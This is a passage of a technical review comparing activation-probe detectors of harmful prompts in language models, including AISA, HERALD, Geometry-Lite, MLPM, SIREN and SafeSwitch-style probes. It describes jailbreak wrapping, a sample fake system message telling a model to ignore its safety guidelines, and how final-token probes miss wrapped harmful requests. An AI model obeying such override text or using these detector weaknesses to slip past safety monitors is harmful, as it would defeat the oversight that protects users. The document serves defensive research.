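Another way to remove attack wording is to use plain requests that differ by a single word. Chu and colleagues compared requests such as how to make a bomb and how to make a model from everyday items. For every head, they measured how much more the final token attended to the changed word when it was harmful:

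score = average over pairs of (weight on "bomb" − weight on "model")

They called the highest-scoring heads harmful detection heads. The evidence so far consists of attention weights. To test whether these heads affect refusal, they swapped the heads' outputs between the two prompts of a pair and measured the signal written by later heads that contribute to refusals.

In five of six models, inserting the head outputs from the harmless prompt into the harmful one removed 20% to 35% of the difference in the refusal signal between the two prompts, and the reverse swap produced 39% to 71% of it. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were only 0.7% and 18%, although the heads were selected by their weights in the same way. The weights were useful for finding candidate heads, but the swap was needed to show which ones affected refusal.

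Neither prompt in these pairs contains jailbreak wording, so the heads can't be responding to that, but they could still be responding to an alarming word. "Kill a Python process" and "stop a Python process" would make a useful extra pair, because a head that tracks harm should respond similarly to both.

### Sixteen heads in AISA

In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) first compared where a detector could read from by training linear probes at 15 positions in every layer, covering attention, the MLP and the residual stream. Their first experiment used a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned to be helpful without safety data, and AEGIS-2, a large collection of labelled safe and unsafe prompts. Probes at most positions were at least as accurate as specialised guard models, whose published accuracies were below 82%.

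The best individual attention heads outperformed every other position, but the average over all heads was lower than the average at any other position. Information about harm seems to be concentrated in some heads and weak in others, which fits the uneven pattern that Yin and colleagues found under jailbreaks.

Part of the best heads' advantage could be luck. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads but only 32 layers, so a search over heads has many more chances to find an unusually high score than a search over one vector per layer. Selecting heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another removes this bias. AISA does this when it chooses its final heads. Heads also still outperformed the other positions when Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied training data.

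The detector reads each head's weighted average of value vectors at the final-token position, just before the head's last matrix turns it into the head output. In Llama 3.1 8B, this average has 128 numbers. Each head has its own linear probe, and Song and colleagues rank the heads by accuracy on validation data, keep the top 16 and average their probabilities. The 16 probes have only 2,064 learned numbers in total. As they added heads, accuracy rose quickly at first. It then levelled off in models with ordinary chat training but fell in models without safety training, presumably because the extra heads contributed more noise than information.

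This takes much less compute than PADD's second run, because the model computes the same vectors anyway. AISA also uses the average probability to influence the reply. Below 0.4 it does nothing, between 0.4 and 0.85 it makes refusal words increasingly likely, and above 0.85 it forces a standard refusal.

Song and colleagues also tracked the heads' predictions across tokens. On harmful prompts, the 16 heads disagreed until the last few template tokens, then converged sharply. They conclude that models use these tokens to finish assessing a prompt before replying. However, the detector's probes are trained on activations at the final token, so they should be most reliable there and less predictable elsewhere. This may explain part of the convergence, though not why it was much weaker on harmless prompts.

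To test whether the signal comes from the base model, the researchers compared probe weights across versions of Llama 3.1 8B with very different training, including one deliberately tuned on harmful material. Many of the probes' directions had a cosine similarity above 0.265 across versions, which two random 128-dimensional directions would rarely exceed. The models therefore share some of the signal the probes use. But all the probes learned from the same prompts, so the shared signal could reflect wording as easily as harm.

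### What AISA's thirteen datasets test

The roughly 8,400 training prompts are unusually varied. They combine nine types of jailbreak with ordinary instructions and forbidden questions with harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and they include plain and adversarial versions of both harmful and harmless prompts. Song and colleagues credit half of AISA's success to this collection, and other detectors also improved when trained on it.

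They tried AISA on 12 models and report detailed results for five. Five of the 13 test datasets come from the same sources as the training data, and one of those is simply the other four combined. The table therefore also gives the average for the eight remaining datasets:

| Detector | Accuracy, all 13 datasets | Accuracy, eight datasets from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| AISA on Llama 2 13B | 0.920 | 0.940 |
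| AISA on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.919 | 0.931 |
| AISA on Qwen3 8B | 0.913 | 0.928 |
| AISA on Mistral 7B | 0.901 | 0.923 |
| AISA on GPT-OSS 20B | 0.890 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5 mini, asked to classify | 0.920 | 0.940 |
| GradSafe | 0.832 | 0.922 |

AISA uses only 16 small probes but matches GPT-5 mini even on prompts from unfamiliar sources. It outperforms GradSafe, an earlier detector that compares gradients (the changes a prompt would cause in the model's parameters during training), mostly on familiar sources. The two are close on the other eight datasets.

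These datasets cover more of the useful comparisons than those used to test PADD and AttentionDefense. With Llama 3.1 8B, AISA flagged 99.8% of AdvBench's plainly worded harmful requests, so it can't depend on jailbreak wording alone. It was 93% accurate on XSTest and passed 99% of the harmless prompts in OKTest. Both sets include harmless prompts with alarming words, so a detector that relied on such words would fail on both.

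The hardest comparison was between forbidden questions and harmless questions that sound harmful. Although AISA was trained on prompts from both sources, its accuracy was only 69% to 79% across the five models. GPT-5 mini scored 76%, so some of the difficulty may lie in the prompts or their labels.

The results are weaker evidence of how AISA handles harmless requests in jailbreak wording. On WildJailbreak, which contains such prompts, AISA's accuracy was between 79% and 87%. But the test portion has about 2,000 harmful prompts and only 200 harmless ones, so a detector that flagged everything would score about 90%. Song and colleagues don't separately report the false-alarm rate on the harmless prompts. They also left out optimised suffixes such as GCG's, arguing that these take a lot of compute to produce and are easy to disrupt, so AISA's results don't cover the attack that PADD missed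 most often.

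## Detectors that combine many layers

AISA averages 16 attention heads from wherever in the network they work best. Other detectors read the same token in every layer, which gives each prompt a series of scores. Researchers disagree about what makes that series useful. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, hold that a harmful prompt's score rises steadily with depth, so the shape of its path is informative. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, find that movement between layers adds almost nothing to knowing which side of a boundary each layer is on. (Both concern paths through the layers at one token, not paths from token to token.)

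### HERALD and the rising score

Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector, HERALD, reads the prompt's last token. For each layer ℓ, it learns a direction by linear discriminant analysis:

v(ℓ) ∝ S(ℓ)⁻¹ · (mean of harmful − mean of harmless)

Here S is the covariance within the two groups. The formula corrects the difference of means for the ways in which prompts of the same kind vary, so a coordinate that mostly follows prompt length, for example, counts for less. The layer's score is a cosine:

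p(ℓ) = cos(h(ℓ), v(ℓ))

Each layer has its own direction that separates the groups. A rising score therefore means that the hidden state points more closely along each successive layer's direction, not that it moves along one fixed line.

In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts score near zero until about layer 8 and then climb to 0.4 or more, while harmless prompts stay flat or waver around zero. HERALD reduces each prompt's scores across the layers to seven numbers: the final score, the mean, the total rise, the average curvature, the share of steps that go up, the first layer above a threshold (the onset layer) and the score at that layer. A neural network with 288 parameters then uses these numbers to classify the prompt.

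Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix, a collection of plain and adversarial prompts, and tested it on eight collections. Its average macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged from 84.7 to 89.3 across four models. The best of four guard models, which the paper does not name, scored 87.8, so HERALD beat it only with OLMo2 7B. Mohammad and Bayazıt also write that HERALD beat every guard on WildJailbreak with all four models, but their results show this only for OLMo2, with which it scored 98.4 against the best guard's 96.9. With the other three models, it scored between 92.1 and 95.8.

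Mohammad and Bayazıt found that, in Llama, jailbreaks crossed the threshold at layer 7.4 on average and direct harmful requests at layer 14.2. This is evidence against their explanation of the steady rise, which is that jailbreaks reveal their intent gradually. If disguised intent took longer to work out, jailbreaks should cross later than direct requests. Easily recognised jailbreak wording would produce an early crossing. The explanation also treats layers as stages of reading, although the last token can attend to the whole prompt at every layer.

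The direction affects behaviour. On 200 jailbreaks that the models normally refuse, removing it at the layer where the score rises most steeply cut Llama's refusals from 94.5% to 61%. Removing it at layer 4 or layer 30 lowered them only to 89% and 88%, respectively. Mohammad and Bayazıt report no comparison with removing a random direction, and they measured only refusals, not judgements of harm.

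### How Geometry-Lite separates position from movement

Sim and Park compute margins, which give the side of a boundary that a hidden state is on and how far away it is. Positive margins mean safe, the reverse of HERALD's scores. They use three kinds of boundary:

centroid margin = ‖h − unsafe mean‖ − ‖h − safe mean‖

neighbour margin = average distance to the 8 nearest unsafe training prompts − average distance to the 8 nearest safe ones

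linear margin = w · z + b

In the last formula, z is the standardised hidden state, and logistic regression supplies w and b for each layer.

Each boundary gives one margin per layer, and Geometry-Lite summarises each boundary's margins with 13 numbers. Seven describe position, such as the final margin and the share of layers on the unsafe side. Two describe movement towards the unsafe side, and four describe shape, such as the first layer to cross the boundary and how direct the path is. Logistic regression combines the 39 numbers from the three boundaries, and leaving out the position, movement or shape numbers shows how much that group contributes.

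### Two paths to the same score

Suppose a model has five layers and two prompts get these scores, with higher meaning more harmful:

| Prompt | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Late jump | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

With the boundary at 0.15, the two methods would measure:

| Measure | Steady rise | Late jump |
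|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total rise | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean score | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Steps that go up | 100% | 50% |
| Average curvature | 0 | 0.47 |
| Onset layer | 3 | 5 |
| Layers on the harmful side | 60% | 20% |
| Total upward movement | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Unlike a probe on the last layer, both multi-layer methods can distinguish these prompts. HERALD can use the onset layer and the share of upward steps. Geometry-Lite needs only position, because the first prompt is on the harmful side of the boundary in three layers and the second in one. When a path crosses the boundary once and stays on the harmful side, its onset layer determines its share of harmful layers, and vice versa.

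Suppose a third prompt has scores of 0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. It matches the steady prompt in final score, mean, total rise and share of harmful layers, but only half of its steps go up. HERALD's account implies that it is less likely to be harmful than the steady prompt, whereas the two are equally suspicious if only position matters.

### How much movement adds

Sim and Park tested nine chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on seven collections, including XSTest, WildJailbreak and ToxicChat. The table gives average AUROC, first with all seven collections in training and then with each one left out in turn:

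| Detector | Familiar collections | Collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| Geometry-Lite, position only | 0.954 | 0.898 |
| Geometry-Lite, movement only | 0.900 | 0.795 |
| Geometry-Lite, shape only | 0.851 | 0.776 |
| Geometry-Lite, all features | 0.955 | 0.898 |

Movement carries some information, but position already contains nearly all of it. Adding movement and shape to position corrected 108 of 23,481 classifications and made 62 correct ones wrong.

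Reading many layers improves detection at strict thresholds more than it improves these AUROCs. On familiar collections, Geometry-Lite detected 41% of unsafe prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 34% for the best single layer.

HERALD's results agree with this more closely than the two papers' conclusions agree with each other. Sim and Park count the total rise as position, since it depends only on the first and last layers. Under that classification, HERALD's position features (final score, mean and total rise) reach 85.5 in Llama, 85.2 in Mistral and 88.5 in OLMo2, and the remaining features add 0.8 to 1.1 points. Some of that gain may also come from position, because HERALD has no feature for the share of layers on the harmful side and the onset layer can stand in for it.

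It is uncertain how much the onset layer helps, though Mohammad and Bayazıt consider it the most useful addition. In Llama, adding it last raises the score from 86.1 to 86.3, but removing it from the full set lowers the score from 86.3 to 85.4. The two differences should be equal, because both are between the full set and the same set without the onset layer.

Mohammad and Bayazıt also trained a network on the raw scores of all layers, with the same number of parameters as HERALD. It scored 85.2 in Llama, compared with HERALD's 86.3. The difference seems to favour describing the path explicitly, although with 32 inputs and 288 parameters, the raw-score network could have had only about eight hidden units, while HERALD has 32. A recurrent network with about 900 parameters, which processes the scores in order, reached 85.7.

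One of Sim and Park's comparisons partly supports HERALD. They trained a recurrent network on the change in the full hidden state from each layer to the next. On WildJailbreak, which they left out of training, the network reached an AUROC of 0.984, while a weighted sum of linear margins reached 0.965. On DoNotAnswer, the figures were 0.968 and 0.933. However, the changes add up to the difference between the first and last layers' hidden states, so the network could have recovered information about the hidden state's position from them. Geometry-Lite did slightly better than both methods on these two collections.

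### Which boundary survives a change of benchmark

The kind of boundary mattered more than movement did. Sim and Park looked separately at the three collections they considered hardest: BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF. The last two columns show results when the detector had not trained on the collection under test:

| Boundary | AUROC, all familiar collections | AUROC, hard collection left out | Detection at 5% false alarms, hard collection left out |
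|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.883 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Neighbours | 0.942 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Linear | 0.950 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

The centroid boundary, which uses only the two means, separates safe from unsafe prompts least well on the training collections but best on the new one. In the last third of the layers, the linear boundary's standardised separation fell from 2.80 on the training collections to 0.85 on the new one, while the centroid boundary's fell only from 1.05 to 0.96. Most of the linear boundary's extra separation on the training collections therefore came from features specific to them, much like the dataset shortcuts that Fomin found.

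Difference-of-means scores do not always outperform linear margins. With ToxicChat left out, a weighted sum of difference-of-means scores reached 0.877, compared with 0.799 for a weighted sum of linear margins. With DoNotAnswer left out, the linear margins did better, reaching 0.933 compared with 0.868 for difference-of-means.

### MLPM, a weighted sum without order

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, used the same four models, training collection and eight test collections as HERALD. Their detector, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator or MLPM, stores a harmful and a harmless prototype for each layer, which are the average activations of the two groups. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt's activation h to each prototype μ:

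d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The covariance Σ makes a given distance count for less along directions in which prompts vary a lot anyway. Because both groups share Σ, the boundary between the prototypes depends on the same kind of direction as HERALD's. MLPM turns the two distances into a probability P(ℓ) that the prompt is harmful. (The published formula lacks a minus sign and would favour the more distant prototype.) It then combines the layers:

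score = σ(Σ w(ℓ) · P(ℓ))

The second Σ sums over layers. Training penalises the size of the weights w(ℓ), so many become zero. The score does not depend on the order of the layers.

| Model | HERALD, last layer | HERALD, all layers | MLPM, last layer | MLPM, many layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.7 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.4 | 86.3 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| OLMo2 7B | 87.8 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
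| Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 84.7 | 85.4 | 86.0 |

HERALD's scores are macro-F1 and MLPM's are F1, so the gains are easier to compare than the scores themselves. Reading more layers raised HERALD's score by 1.6 points on average and MLPM's by 1.7. A sum that ignores layer order therefore helped about as much as a description of the path, which favours Sim and Park's view.

Changing the distance measure improved the score more than adding layers did. With Euclidean distance, the last layer of Llama scored 77.2. Switching to Mahalanobis distance added 9 points, and using more layers added another 2.

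MLPM beat WildGuard, the best guard model in the comparison with a score of 88.9, only when used with OLMo2. It beat Llama Guard 3 (79.6) and IBM's Granite Guardian (85.6) with all four models. MLPM adds less than 0.001% to the computation of reading a prompt. Its developers estimate that it needs under a megabyte of storage, compared with about 16 gigabytes for a typical guard model. HERALD's requirements are similarly small.

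MLPM scored 88.3 with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and 78.3 with the base version. The gap was smaller (88.0 and 82.6) on WildGuardMix, the source of the training prompts, so the detector trained on the base model's activations transferred less well.

Both detectors had trouble with social stereotypes. MLPM misclassified the same 24% of stereotype prompts in WildGuardMix with each of the four models, whereas it classified every cyberattack prompt correctly with at least one. In HERALD's measurements, the signal for stereotypes started in later layers and rose less steadily than for any other category. The uneven rise may simply reflect a signal that is weak at every layer.

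### A signal that falls in the last layers

A measurement on a much larger model complicates the picture of a steady rise. In a LessWrong post, Hoffend (2025) compared 300 sets of three prompts in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Each set consists of a base prompt, a harmful variant and a paraphrase of the base. The signal in each layer is

signal = distance(base, variant) − distance(base, paraphrase)

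where distance is one minus the cosine. For plainly worded harmful variants, the signal grew until layers 75 to 77 and then lost 6% to 13% by the end. For the 60 jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then lost 51%.

The distance grows for plain requests, similar to HERALD's rising score, but it shrinks for jailbreaks, which contradicts HERALD's finding that the score rises most steadily for jailbreaks. The measurement provides little evidence for or against Sim and Park's view, because the distance between two prompts doesn't show whether either one is on the safe or unsafe side.

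The signal may not measure harm in jailbreaks. In the post's sample jailbreak set, the base prompt asks how to break into a car, and the variant asks the same question after a fake system message telling the model to ignore its safety guidelines. The signal there reflects what the fake message changes. If it fell in the late layers, the model's states for the two versions would be becoming more alike, which could happen if the model were about to give both the same reply. Hoffend suggests that the late layers might override a recognised danger, but acknowledges that the experiment lacks harmless requests in jailbreak formatting.

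### SIREN's selected neurons

HERALD and MLPM reduce each layer to a single score. SIREN, a detector that Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, developed, keeps many separate numbers from each layer. It works in four steps:

1. Average each layer's activations over all tokens, using both the residual stream and the MLP.
2. Train a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
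3. Keep the coordinates with the largest weights until their share of the total weight passes a threshold. If four weights were 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the threshold 75%, SIREN would keep the first two.
4. Multiply each layer's selected coordinates by a layer weight, join them into one long vector and classify it with a small neural network.

The layer weight comes from the probes' F1 scores on validation data:

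α(ℓ) = (F1 of layer ℓ − lowest F1) / (highest F1 − lowest F1)

If three layers scored 70, 76 and 80, their weights would be 0, 0.6 and 1. In the two models tested, this weighting raised macro-F1 by 1.3 points over equal weighting. Jiao and colleagues call the selected coordinates safety neurons. In Llama 3.2 1B, using only 571 of the 32,706 coordinates gave a score of 84.0, and using all 32,706 gave 85.7.

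The researchers compared SIREN with guard models built from the same underlying models, using seven collections of prompts and replies:

| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 (Llama Guard 3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 (Llama Guard 3) |

The researchers trained SIREN on the training portions of all seven collections, so it could learn each one's definition of harm, but they ran the guard models as released, without fine-tuning them on the same data. Qwen3Guard still did better than SIREN on ToxicChat and WildGuard at both sizes. In a fairer test, on a collection absent from SIREN's training, SIREN beat the 8B guard by an average of 11.2 points, but that test used models' reasoning traces rather than users' prompts.

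SIREN trains 14 million parameters for Qwen3 4B, about 250 times fewer than fine-tuning the whole model. Jiao and colleagues also estimate that a guard model needs four times as much computation as SIREN to classify a text. Their formula counts the four tokens the guard generates but leaves out the 128-token input, which takes far more computation to read. If the input were included, the guard would need only 2% to 3% more computation than a single pass. SIREN saves computation mainly when it runs on the model that answers the user, because that model reads the prompt anyway.

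### Why "the middle layers" is a rough answer

Jiao and colleagues' single-layer probes on Qwen3 4B did best in the middle layers, at about 79, and the full detector scored nearly 8 points higher. Some of that gain may come from SIREN's nonlinear classifier and not from the extra layers. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which classifies records of AI agents' actions, also finds a peak before the end of Qwen3 4B. Other models give different answers:

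| Study | Model | Where detection worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Middle layers |
| *Agent Safety From Within* | Qwen3 4B | Layer 22 of 36 |
| Fomin | Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 27, numbered from 0 to 31 |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B | Last third |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Mistral 7B | Middle third |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | Middle layers (largest weights) |
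| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | OLMo2 7B | Final layers (largest weights) |

The studies' results match for Mistral and OLMo2 but not for Llama. The studies use different activations from different tokens. Also, a layer that is accurate on its own can get a weight of zero in a combination if it repeats its neighbour, so a layer's weight doesn't measure its individual accuracy.

Early layers perform worst in most of these comparisons, although Weng and colleagues found that attention updates there already separate harmful from harmless prompts. A probe on an early layer may mostly detect subject matter. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on layer 8 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.643, but it distinguished two sets of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866. A probe on layer 16 reached 0.933 on harmful versus harmless prompts.

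Excluding the final layers is harder to justify. They prepare the hidden state for predicting the next word, which could make information about harm less accessible, but detection performance often drops only slightly. In *Agent Safety From Within*, macro-F1 fell from 80.9 at layer 22 to 79.0 at the last layer. On Fomin's held-out datasets, accuracy was 82.3% at layer 27 and 81.8% at layer 31.

A layer chosen on validation data for the whole mixture may not be the best one for its harder parts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the layer Sim and Park chose this way and the final layer both had an AUROC of 0.947 overall. On the three hard collections, the chosen layer scored 0.875 and the final layer 0.888.

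## Harmful requests that a final-token probe misses

A detector that reads a prompt's activations across layers, but only at the last token, can miss a harmful request in the middle of a long jailbreak because little trace of the request may remain at the end. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested this with probes modelled on SafeSwitch, a safeguard that Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*.

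SafeSwitch uses two probes. One estimates whether the request is harmful, and the other estimates whether the model will comply:

P(unsafe reply) = P(harmful request) × P(model complies)

If the product exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch adjusts the model's output layer to favour a refusal. The product can't exceed either factor, so a harmful request that scores 0.17 on the first probe won't trigger the safeguard, whatever the second probe predicts. Doda tested only the first probe, a small two-layer network that reads the final-token position.

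The training data avoid one problem that Wang and colleagues found. For each harmful request in SORRY-Bench, Han and colleagues had GPT-4 write a harmless version with the same sentence structure. For example, a request for household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became a request for desserts to serve at a friend's party. They also added ordinary questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

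### The same requests, plain and wrapped

Doda used SafeSwitch's published probe for Llama 3.1 8B and trained equivalent ones for Mistral 7B and OLMo-3 7B. The main test compared SORRY-Bench requests that were not in the training data with the same requests inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench. The threshold was 0.5 throughout:

| Prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo-3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
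| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The requests are the same, so the wrapping must account for the drop. Plain requests from unfamiliar sources caused no such problem. The probes flagged at least 99.2% of AdvBench and 96.2% of HarmBench, while Wang and colleagues' probes missed most of the prompts in both. Training on harmless prompts with matching sentence structures may explain part of this improvement, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

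Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but it would also cause more false alarms on XSTest. Han and colleagues had already seen both kinds of error. Their probes flagged a question about killing a mosquito and missed a harmful request that came after two harmless ones in a list.

The model may still refuse a request that the probe misses, so a miss is not necessarily a successful jailbreak. Doda doesn't report how the models replied, which makes the misses harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found that the final-token position reflects refusal more than harmfulness. A final-token probe may therefore score a wrapped request low because the model is about to comply, even if it represents the harm elsewhere.

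### Why a wider probe does not help

The probe's first layer compares the hidden state with 64 weight vectors and so reduces 4,096 numbers to 64. This could discard the information needed to recognise a wrapped request. Doda therefore trained wider probes, which flagged these percentages of the wrapped requests:

| Number of weight vectors | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo-3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
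| 64 | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| 128 | 74.3 | 83.1 | 58.2 |
| 256 | 75.8 | 90.4 | 54.6 |
| 512 | 76.3 | 91.9 | 56.2 |
| 1,024 | 78.0 | 87.6 | 55.7 |

Llama's probe improved slightly, Mistral's varied without a clear trend, and OLMo-3's got worse.

To find out what the original probes could detect, Doda measured how much of a given direction d lies in the space that the weight vectors span:

visible share = ‖part of d inside that space‖² / ‖d‖²

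Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and the probe has two weight vectors, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Together they span the first two coordinates, so a change in the third number has no effect on the probe's score, however large it is. For the direction (2, 1, 2), the part that affects the score is (2, 1, 0), which accounts for 5/9, or 56%, of the direction's squared length. For the direction (1, 0, 7), that share is 1/50, or 2%.

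Doda applied this measure to the direction from the average harmless training prompt to the average missed jailbreak. The visible share was 3.5% in Llama, 2.4% in Mistral and 3.2% in OLMo-3, not much more than the 1.6% expected for a random direction. For the direction from harmless to harmful training prompts, the visible share was 9% to 12.6%.

The example also suggests why extra width doesn't help. A third weight vector, (0, 0, 1), would let the probe read the third number. But if plain harmful and plain harmless prompts have similar values there, training won't teach the probe to use it. The real probes were trained only on plain prompts, so they had no examples of what distinguishes a harmful request inside a jailbreak.

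However, a small visible share doesn't prove that the probe is missing information about harm. Missed jailbreaks differ from harmless training prompts in the text wrapped around the request as well as in the request itself, and a good harm detector should ignore that wrapping. The calculation also includes only jailbreaks that the probe scored low, so their average is unlikely to lie far along the directions that raise its score. The probes caught 95% of plain harmful requests even with a visible share of about 10%.

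Doda also compared the jailbreaks that each probe caught with those it missed. Within the visible space, the direction from missed to caught jailbreaks had a cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.78 with the direction from harmless to harmful training prompts. Doda concludes that the probe catches a jailbreak when its final hidden state still resembles that of a plain harmful request. This is plausible, but Doda grouped the jailbreaks by the probe's scores, so some alignment was almost inevitable.

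### High scores on the request itself

Doda next ran the same probe on every token of the prompt. Token matching could locate the original request in 87 of 250 missed jailbreaks for Llama, 65 of 118 for Mistral and 127 of 328 for OLMo-3. In all of these prompts, the probe's score passed the threshold at some token in the request. The highest score in the request averaged between 0.946 and 0.998, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 at the final token. Plain harmful requests averaged at least 0.89 at the final token.

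These results are only weak evidence that the model recognises the harmful request and that the signal then fades before the end of the prompt, because harmless prompts also produce high scores. When Doda used the highest score anywhere in the prompt, the probes flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest prompt. In Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 on XSTest, the same as on the harmful requests inside missed jailbreaks.

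A probe trained only on final tokens may give unreliable scores at other positions. Scoring more tokens also creates more chances for a false alarm. If harmless tokens independently scored above the threshold 2% of the time, 87% of harmless 100-token prompts would contain at least one such token.

XSTest prompts are much shorter than that, so occasional errors can't explain why the probes flagged all of them. The cause could be a token that every prompt shares. The chat template's opening tokens come before the user's message, so their hidden states never vary. If the probe scored one of them above 0.5, taking the maximum over the whole prompt would flag every prompt. Doda doesn't report which tokens scored highest.

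Llorente-Saguer had more success with max-pooling, but fitted the direction to pooled activations, so the training and test data had the same form.

### Averages, maximums and windows

Probes trained to combine tokens face a similar trade-off. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, most of it computer code:

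| How the probe combines tokens | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0% |
| Maximum, trained with attention weights | 0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, trained as a maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, trained as a maximum, 20 heads | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

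A 50-token request makes up only 0.005% of a million-token prompt, so it barely affects the average. The maximum finds it but can also react to a single token in harmless code. The window method requires high scores close together, and the rest of the prompt can't dilute them. (It also uses attention weights within each window.)

He and colleagues average their probe's scores over 16-token windows and train on the mean of the eight highest windows, so one technical term in a harmless conversation about biology is less likely to cause an alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method improved detection by 35.55% relative to earlier probes that also score text as it arrives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports its best results from smoothing scores across neighbouring tokens and giving high-scoring tokens extra weight during training.

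The best way to combine tokens also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six methods for recognising conversations that could have serious consequences, such as those about medical problems. Reading only the last token consistently did badly, while plain and weighted averages did best. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. For HERALD, however, Mohammad and Bayazıt found that the last token worked better than the first token or an average.

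### Scoring the whole path of tokens

Doda also tried modeling the whole sequence of hidden states in the user's message. He first used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each token's hidden state to 64 numbers that capture as much of the variation as possible. He then fitted two hidden Markov models to these sequences, one on plain harmful prompts and the other on plain harmless ones.

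A hidden Markov model assumes that each token belongs to one of several unobserved states, in this case two. Each state has a typical range of activations and a certain probability of following the other. The model uses these to calculate the likelihood of a whole sequence, z₁ to z_T. The detector's score is

s = [log p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)] / T

A positive score means the sequence fits the harmful model better. Dividing by the number of tokens, T, stops long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long.

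Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and we ignore the links between neighbouring tokens. One token is eight times as likely under the harmful model as under the harmless one, and each of the other nine is 0.7 times as likely. The combined ratio is 8 × 0.7⁹, or about 0.32, so s is (log 0.32) / 10, or about −0.11. The other nine tokens outweigh the suspicious one, whereas taking the maximum would score the prompt on the suspicious token alone.

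Doda chose the threshold using only the plain training prompts:

| Model | Wrapped harmful requests flagged | Final-token misses recovered | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

The sequence model catches more wrapped requests than the final-token probe and raises fewer false alarms on XSTest. The prompts therefore contain information that the final-token probe doesn't use, but that information may not be about harm. The test has no harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates, so a detector that responded to the templates themselves could do equally well. Training on harmless questions from SQuAD might also have helped reduce false alarms on XSTest, which consists mostly of short questions.

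Prompt length could also play a part. The rank correlation between length and score ranged from −0.03 to 0.29 within the jailbreaks and from 0.30 to 0.48 within XSTest. Doda takes this as evidence that the score isn't simply a measure of length within either set. But the correlations don't show how much a difference in length between the two sets helps separate them.

It is also unclear whether the order of the tokens matters. In a hidden Markov model, order affects the score only through the transitions between states. Much of the improvement could come from averaging evidence over many tokens. A probe trained on the language model's average hidden state would have been a useful comparison. Doda presents the sequence model as a way to diagnose the final-token probe's failures, not as a detector ready for use.

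*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) also tracks a signal across the prompt. It measures the entropy of the model's next-word prediction in an intermediate layer at each token, which is high when the model is uncertain. Average entropy is a poor indicator of whether a prompt is harmful, but the trend in entropy from the start of the prompt to the end is more informative. On harmful prompts, entropy tends to fall in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma, so the direction has to be set separately for each model. The trend separated harmful from harmless prompts less well when the harmless ones came from JailbreakBench, where they resemble harmful requests in style, so it may partly reflect wording.

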